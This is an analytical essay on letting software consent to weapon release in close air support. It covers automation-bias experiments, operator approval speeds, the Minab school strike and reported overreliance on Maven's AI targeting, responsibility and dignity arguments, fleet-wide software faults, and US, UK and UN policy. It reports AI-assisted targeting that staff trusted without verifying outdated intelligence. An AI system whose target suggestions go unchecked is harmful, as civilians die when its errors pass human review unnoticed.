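| | Bad attacks that go ahead, out of 100 | Justified attacks stopped, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone, checking every attack | 10 | 10 |
| Pilot and program, both checking every attack | 1 | 19 |
| Pilot checks half, and silence permits release | 5.5 | 14.5 |
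| Pilot checks half, and silence prevents release | 0.5 | 59.5 |

A designer who expects jamming or overload has to choose between the options in the last two rows. Treating silence as permission lets through 11 times as many bad attacks, but treating it as refusal stops more than half of the justified ones. A patrol under fire might not survive without air support.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make the pilot miss the same bad attacks as the program, even if the two would have failed on different scenes when working separately. Suppose each catches 90% of bad attacks alone, but the pilot takes a shorter look whenever the program reports that the area is clear, and so catches only 60% of the bad attacks the program missed. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%, of bad attacks, four times the 1% they would miss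 if their checks were independent.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use advice from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their first answer after seeing a suggestion said to come from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

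The participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't give an error rate for pilots. The experience that mattered was with AI, not with identifying aircraft. The result suggests that a short introductory course could make operators trust the program more without making them good at spotting its mistakes.

In another experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants pictures of enemies and civilians, then asked them to classify one of the pictures and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They couldn't look at the picture again, so the robot's response was their only new information. A crew with live video can look again if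 it has time and the advice prompts it to.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, most of them unrelated to warfare, in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate and worse when the AI was. This is a particular problem for the advice arrangement, because the pilot has to know when to overrule the program. As the software improves, a pilot who wrongly overrules it may lose some of the benefit.

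The opposite mistake is to ignore good warnings. In the 1,000 attacks above, the program would correctly flag 45 of the 50 bad ones and wrongly flag 95 of the others, so about two warnings in three would be false. A crew that noticed this might start dismissing the warnings. Designers can help by having the pilot record a judgment before seeing the program's, and by making the program show the patch of video that triggered a warning. But recording a judgment takes time, and showing the video doesn't help when the program gives no warning.

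### Approving targets in seconds

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, criticizes human consent more radically in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that an operator who approves machine-chosen targets in seconds isn't exercising judgment, and that the approval often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

He argues that human approval of each attack needs a working radio link, enough time and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Drones make movement extremely dangerous in a belt roughly 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Jamming there routinely cuts the link, so the operator's role may end when the software locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact. Where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can properly review.

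Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, and people still validate the targets. That is one every 50 seconds, day and night. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each, which is well within the means of an army. But detections come in bursts, and Ukraine is short of people. The same article reports that front-line units are at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week.

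The time a person takes to approve an attack is, by itself, a poorer measure of judgment than whether the person has information the program lacks and could realistically refuse. A controller who has watched a street for an hour may need only two seconds to approve an attack on a window he is taking fire from. An officer who sees a new red box on a screen every minute may spend 20 seconds on each and learn nothing beyond what the software displays.

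An air force could measure how well operators catch bad targets by planting some among the good ones in an exercise. An operator who caught half of the planted errors would have only about a 3% chance of approving five in a row. If operators regularly approved all five, their consent would add little. An air force couldn't learn this from approval rates on real missions, because an operator who approves 99% of targets may be careless or may be receiving good ones.

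Carey wants commanders to make their decisions earlier, when they have time. They would choose which targets a system may attack and under what rules, as the captain of a warship with the Aegis air-defence system does now. They would also divide the battlefield into cells and set a maximum level of autonomy for each cell for a limited time. A drone's software could enforce these limits even under jamming by using the drone's own clock and navigation. The drone would switch to its most restrictive mode when the time ran out or it crossed a boundary.

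Carey's scheme fits close air support badly. Its low-risk cell, where a suitably certified system could attack freely, contains no civilians or friendly forces, so it couldn't include the patrol that needs help. A cell's classification could also become wrong within minutes if a bus arrived. Carey accepts that keeping the cells correct as the battle moves is "the real work". He also concedes that people can still approve each attack deliberately where the enemy isn't jamming the link, and that drones on fibre-optic cables can't be jammed.

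The Cipher Brief article proposes keeping human consent for slow, high-stakes decisions and allowing supervised autonomy for fast defensive ones, such as those made by Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that destroys incoming drones without anyone approving each shot. Shooting down an uncrewed drone by mistake is usually a far smaller error than bombing civilians. The rule does not clearly cover a patrol calling for air support under fire, because that decision is both fast and high-stakes.

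### Wingmen as a source of time

Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) that uncrewed wingmen could slow the decision to attack rather than speed it up. A wingman flying ahead could draw missile fire and expose hostile radars. A pilot who isn't dodging missiles has more time to compare sensor readings, look for civilians, reconsider the direction of attack and, if necessary, abort. The wingman could also take over navigation and watch for threats, but a person would still choose the target.

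The law would then require more of the pilot, because the duty of precaution depends on what is feasible. Khachatryan points out that a pilot with more time and a clearer picture has fewer excuses for a mistake.

The Kunduz hospital strike gives his argument some support. The gunship's crew lost track of the right building after a suspected missile drove them to a more distant orbit, and a wingman that took the risk might have let them stay closer. But the crew then watched the hospital for more than an hour, so lack of time doesn't explain why they didn't correct the mistake. A drone crew in no danger also watched the Uruzgan convoy for hours.

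Extra time is useful mainly if the crew uses it to get new information. A wingman might help by looking at the house from the other side or by making the low, loud pass that the F-15E crew proposed over the Kunduz tankers. Neither can remove the danger to the patrol, which is often why crews hurry in close air support.

Supervising a wingman also takes time. Search, the test pilot, says that one keystroke changed his job from flying to something like handling a dog. On the first live flight with the shared autonomy software, the aircraft only had to hold a height and speed within a marked area. When it made an inappropriate turn, he had to order it onto a planned heading. An expert was on call throughout, which won't be true in combat. Search thinks one person might manage hundreds of aircraft patrolling fixed areas, but a fighter pilot racing to an interception may be able to give a wingman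 only one instruction every five minutes.

Suppose a wingman saves the pilot 60 seconds in each attack but needs 15 seconds of supervision, for a net gain of 45 seconds. Three more wingmen that each need 15 seconds of supervision but save no further time would cancel that gain. The real figures are unknown because Khachatryan offers an argument but no measurements. He warns that a pilot may trust a target cue from a wingman that has just drawn off a missile, and that jamming or deception may corrupt the wingman's reports. He wants trials with jamming, decoys and civilians present, in which pilots must verify targets and abort attacks while supervising the wingman. He also suggests deliberately making the system misclassify objects to see whether the pilots notice.

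### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The strike reveals little about last-second judgment because it was planned and used long-range missiles, with no patrol waiting for help and no crew overhead to see a playground. But it shows how people and software can each fail to supply a check that the other lacks.

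The fullest published findings on the strike on the school come from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe American forces carried out the strike. The mission concluded that they had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, but failed to verify it adequately and acted recklessly. It also concluded that the attack was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The finding of recklessness is consistent with President Trump's statement in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose.

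The Pentagon's inquiry is a weaker basis for public conclusions, because what outsiders know of it comes from anonymous officials. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

Those officials mostly describe a data failure. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that someone had later painted a sports field on the asphalt and the walls blue and pink. But according to people briefed on preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the school a military target when the agency passed it to Central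 Command. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike are less consistent. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said people were at fault. By September, officials familiar with the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven system and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports Palantir's reply that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

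These accounts are compatible if staff trusted the software to do a job that nobody had given it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show that the school was one of them.

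The staff and the software both worked from a record that called the school a military site, so they would miss the same error however carefully they read it, and using both would not lower the miss rate. A separate check might have helped, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site. The officials also said that Maven had shortened work on target lists from hours to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and commanders could have used some of the time saved to look at recent pictures of each target.

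Three of CNN's sources made a more serious allegation, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". No published finding confirms their account. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to warn them, unless the alerts were in different software or reached different people.

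After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new tools that search the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but the reports don't include a count or a false-alarm rate. If CNN's sources are right, another alert that a hurried officer can dismiss may change little. A machine veto would hold the attack until somebody had looked at a recent picture, but it would also hold attacks on genuine headquarters with old files.

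## Whether equal performance would be enough

No public test has shown that a program can match a good crew by making no more wrongful releases and no more wrongful aborts. But if we assume that years of testing had shown this, we can consider whether anyone should let a machine decide as a separate question from how well it decides.

Critics who accept that machines could perform as well as people may still want a person to approve each weapon release. They argue that someone must be accountable for a death, that a process that can't understand the value of a life shouldn't end one, and that one software fault can repeat across a fleet.

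How strong these reasons need to be depends on how much harm results from keeping a person in the process. If the program and the crew perform equally well, and every patrol that needs a crew can have one, insisting on the crew causes no extra errors, so even a modest moral reason could justify it. But suppose 100 patrols call for help in a week and the air force has good crews for only 60. Without the program, the other 40 would get a worse crew or no aircraft.

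### Who answers for a death

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher, wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" that opens when machines learn from experience and their makers can no longer predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a program bombs a family's house because it mistakes a water pipe at the window for a machine gun. Sparrow's argument considers who could fairly take the blame:

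- **The designers** told the air force that the program would sometimes be wrong, and could not have foreseen this particular mistake.
- **The commander** relied on good test results and didn't choose the house. The more freely a machine selects its targets, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it.
- **The machine** can't suffer, so nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.

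Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. On this view, even a highly accurate autonomous weapon is wrong to use if nobody can be held responsible for the people it kills. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility themselves.

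The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for accepting a known risk. A commander who fires artillery beside a village, knowing that shells scatter, is responsible for that choice even though nobody aimed at a particular house. The same reasoning applies to a commander who uses a program with a known error rate. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could agree in advance to bear responsibility for whatever the weapon did. That would give the family someone to hold to account, but punishing an officer for an error that no reasonable care would have prevented seems more symbolic than just.

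A commander's responsibility is harder to establish when the situation changes after approval. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the swarm then attacks individual tanks in a way that violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. In close air support, the situation could change within a minute if a controller cleared an attack on gunmen along a wall and they ran into houses.

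Human consent to a strike doesn't guarantee that anyone is held accountable for a mistake either. The US military disciplined 16 people after the Kunduz hospital strike but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody for the Kabul strike. Sparrow could answer that it would at least have been possible and fair to blame a person in those cases. His argument concerns what could justly happen, so what armies actually do doesn't refute it. But their record does weaken the claim that, in practice, a victim's family gains much justice from having a human crew.

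A crew can also explain its actions without being guilty of anything. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, has described in public how he came to authorise the fire that wounded two of his own men. Software can keep an exact record of the picture, the score and the rule behind a release, which may be more accurate than a frightened person's memory. Someone who wants investigators to find the cause may prefer that record, but only a person can admit to a family that they did wrong.

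Even before machines decide when to release weapons, so many people may be involved in a strike that it is unclear who is responsible. After the Minab strike, officials blamed staff for relying on Maven, and Palantir replied that checking the intelligence wasn't its job. An air force could reduce this problem by recording, before each mission, who accepted the program's error rate, who set its limits and who cleared the attack.

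### Killing without grasping the value of a life

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that a person should make the decision to use lethal force because only a person can understand what it means to end a life. On this view, letting a machine kill someone treats them as an object and so violates their dignity, even if a good crew would also have attacked. The objection applies to enemy fighters as well as civilians.

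Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument in 2015. They imagined a racist soldier who joins an army because he wants to kill people of a certain group, but who obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Many people would still object to sending him because he kills for the wrong reasons. Purves and his colleagues argued that if reasons matter in the soldier's case, a machine should face a similar objection because it has no reasons, though saving enough lives could outweigh this objection.

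The comparison isn't exact, because the racist soldier has contempt for the people he kills, while software, like a falling bomb, has no attitude toward them. Defenders of the dignity argument reply that someone who understood what was at stake chose to drop the bomb. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon understands that too. The disagreement is therefore over whether whoever decides to attack must have considered the particular people in the house or only such people in general.

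Requiring attention to particular people would also rule out some existing human practice. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the pilot may never see the target. The controller may know the people in a house only as the source of machine-gun fire, and a family in the back room could die without anyone having thought about them. If a machine's release is wrong on dignity grounds in that case, it is hard to see why the pilot's would be acceptable.

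A simpler reply is that a civilian's first interest is in not being killed. Suppose a good crew makes five wrongful releases in 1,000 attacks, the program makes three, and each kills three people on average. Insisting on the crew would then lead to six more deaths in every 1,000 attacks. Someone who regards dignity as one consideration among others might accept those deaths, but would have to choose the program if the difference were large enough. If killing by machine is absolutely forbidden, the crew must be used however many more people die, including people who would have preferred the machine.

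Refusing the safer system therefore has victims too, but they are harder to identify than a family killed by software, because nobody can tell which six people the program would have spared. The victims also include soldiers who die because their patrols were left without air support. The case for preventing these soldiers' deaths is somewhat weaker, since soldiers accept some risks that villagers don't, and a program that protects more soldiers may do so by making more attacks possible.

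### The same fault in every aircraft

Two air forces can have the same average error rate but very different worst days. Suppose that each faces 100 attacks a day that it should abort given the facts. One uses human crews, who wrongly carry out 2% of these attacks, with each error independent of the others. The other uses software, which wrongly carries out 1% on most days, but on one day in 50 a fault raises its rate to 51%.

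| Over 50 days | Human crews | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful releases on an ordinary day | 2 | 1 |
| Wrongful releases on the day of the fault | – | 51 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

If crews err independently, the chance of ten or more wrongful releases on a given day is below one in 10,000. The software will exceed ten about once every seven weeks. There is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that 30 days of trials would include no faulty day, in which case the air force would believe that the software made half as many wrongful releases as its crews.

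However, an air force can switch off a faulty program. If it grounded the fleet after ten wrongful releases on the bad day, the software's total would fall from 100 to 59, far below the crews' total. At 51 a day, the first ten would take less than five hours. The Pentagon took more than two weeks to admit that the Kabul strike was a mistake, so an air force might not notice a pattern that quickly. Grounding the fleet would also leave patrols without support until engineers found the fault.

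Recent evidence about monitoring isn't reassuring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different Pentagon AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects out of more than 300 may not be typical.

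Manufacturers may also be unable to stop a faulty fleet themselves. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Troops need to know that a supplier won't cut them off in battle, but a company that discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to act.

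Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that if a weapon's software keeps learning after deployment, its certification may become less certain once it meets conditions that testers never tried, and an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data. If each aircraft learned separately, their faults would differ, but testers would have to check every aircraft. If the aircraft shared what they learned, misleading data fed to one could affect them all.

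Human crews' errors aren't fully independent either, because crews share training, intelligence and habits of thought, such as treating every man of fighting age as a likely enemy. An air force could vary its software by using two programs from different makers, although they might share a fault if they had learned from the same pictures. Testers can measure how closely errors cluster in both people and machines.

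### Where evidence stops

Better tests could settle some of these disputes. Others would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts.

| Claim | What evidence could show | What remains a moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody must be answerable | Whether investigators can trace a release to particular people's choices | Whether each wrongful death requires someone who can fairly take the blame |
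| Killing requires a grasp of life's value | How much crews think about the people below before they release | Whether a decision without that grasp wrongs the victim |
| One fault can spread across a fleet | How often faults occur and how quickly people stop them | Whether 51 wrongful releases in a day are worse than 51 over several months |
| Civilians care most about survival | Which system kills fewer civilians, and which they would choose | Whether their survival outranks every other moral concern |
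| Refusing a safer system has victims | How many people would die because of the refusal | Whether letting those deaths happen is as bad as causing them |

Engineers could do a great deal to answer the claim about faults, which is the most open to evidence. Evidence bears least on the dignity argument, so an air force that dropped its objections as soon as software passed a test would be rejecting that argument, whether it meant to or not.

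### What controllers, officers and the public think

In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (Security Studies, 2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American JTACs and joint fires observers, who help to direct strikes from the ground and would depend on such a machine. Respondents tended to prefer crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when friendly troops were under fire.

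Some of their reasons were practical, such as doubts about whether a distant crew could follow a fast-moving fight, and others were about trust. Macdonald and Schneider wrote elsewhere of a "warm fuzzy" problem, in which troops miss the reassurance of having a pilot overhead when the aircraft is flown from far away.

The survey covered remotely piloted aircraft, where a person still consents to the release, so it doesn't show what controllers think of machine consent. Controllers who distrust a human crew for being far away might distrust software even more, though worries about a radio link wouldn't apply to software on board the aircraft. The answers also measure trust rather than accuracy, and they reflect the troops' side, so a villager might rank the same aircraft differently.

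Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, later surveyed officers at American war colleges about AI-enhanced weapons. In 2023 he described a paradox in which officers could support adopting such weapons without trusting them. This may be because they expected rivals to build them anyway. Support for adopting a weapon therefore doesn't show that an officer would want it overhead during an ambush.

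Public opposition to autonomous weapons is widespread but depends on the question. In a poll by Ipsos published in 2021 and commissioned by campaigners against the weapons, about six in ten respondents across 28 countries opposed them. Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 experiment that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when they seemed more necessary, for example to protect American troops. Close air support protects troops on the ground, so general polls may overstate opposition to using autonomous weapons for it.

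### What American policy allows

The two clearances in the first section's example test what the rules would permit if software gave release consent. One is to bomb the machine gun in the upper window, and the other is to attack any armed men along the street for fifteen minutes.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has no formal definition, according to Just Security. In 2016 American diplomats described it as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. Operators don't need constant control. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and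 the rules of engagement.

The directive only determines which systems need an extra level of formal review before anyone develops them, according to Lawfare. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense, and as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it. Yet an official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon believed it banned autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them.

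American policy would therefore permit a machine to give release consent against the gun in the window without the senior review, because the weapon used would be semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could also permit an autonomous weapon to find armed men along the street, but only after the review or a waiver. The exemption for some autonomous defences that people supervise covers attacks on objects such as incoming missiles, not on people.

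The boundary between the two is not entirely clear, because an operator may also select a "specific target group", and Just Security points out that the directive doesn't say how specific the group must be. The directive's examples are particular formations of aircraft, tanks or ships, so "any hostile soldier" is probably too broad. "The six men behind that wall" might qualify while they stayed together. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* adds that many existing weapons fit several of the American categories, depending on their operating mode.

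The 2026 memorandum required the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. Neither that definition nor the order for an update requires a person to consent to each release. The memorandum makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, and doesn't settle who would answer for civilians killed by mistake.

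CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, even if another machine or a person delivers the bomb. That definition would widen the rules to cover the software even when a pilot presses the button to release the bomb. A Senate panel has also approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported, but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

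### Britain, the Red Cross and the United Nations

Britain's debate is about whether a person must choose each target or may exercise control by setting limits beforehand. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Live supervision would satisfy this, but so could limits set in advance. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to ensure human control and to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined to adopt a definition. It has said it doesn't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, by which it means weapons without such human involvement. The 2022 policy could therefore permit both clearances if officials judged fifteen minutes and one street to be tight enough limits for a village.

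The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would be much stricter. It wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Sending software to look for armed men would be illegal under such a treaty, however accurate the software was. Software that looked only for tanks might be legal, but the committee's 2021 recommendations would allow such weapons only where there are no civilians, which excludes most villages. The proposed ban wouldn't directly cover the gun in the window, because a person chose it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

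These proposals aren't yet law. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, and the states gave them two more years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

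Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

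The conference's outcome therefore neither permits nor forbids letting a machine give consent to release weapons in close air support. Existing law still applies, including the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. A state whose software passed that review could let it attack armed men along a village street without breaking any treaty specific to autonomous weapons. A single objection in 2028 could block a treaty that would change this.
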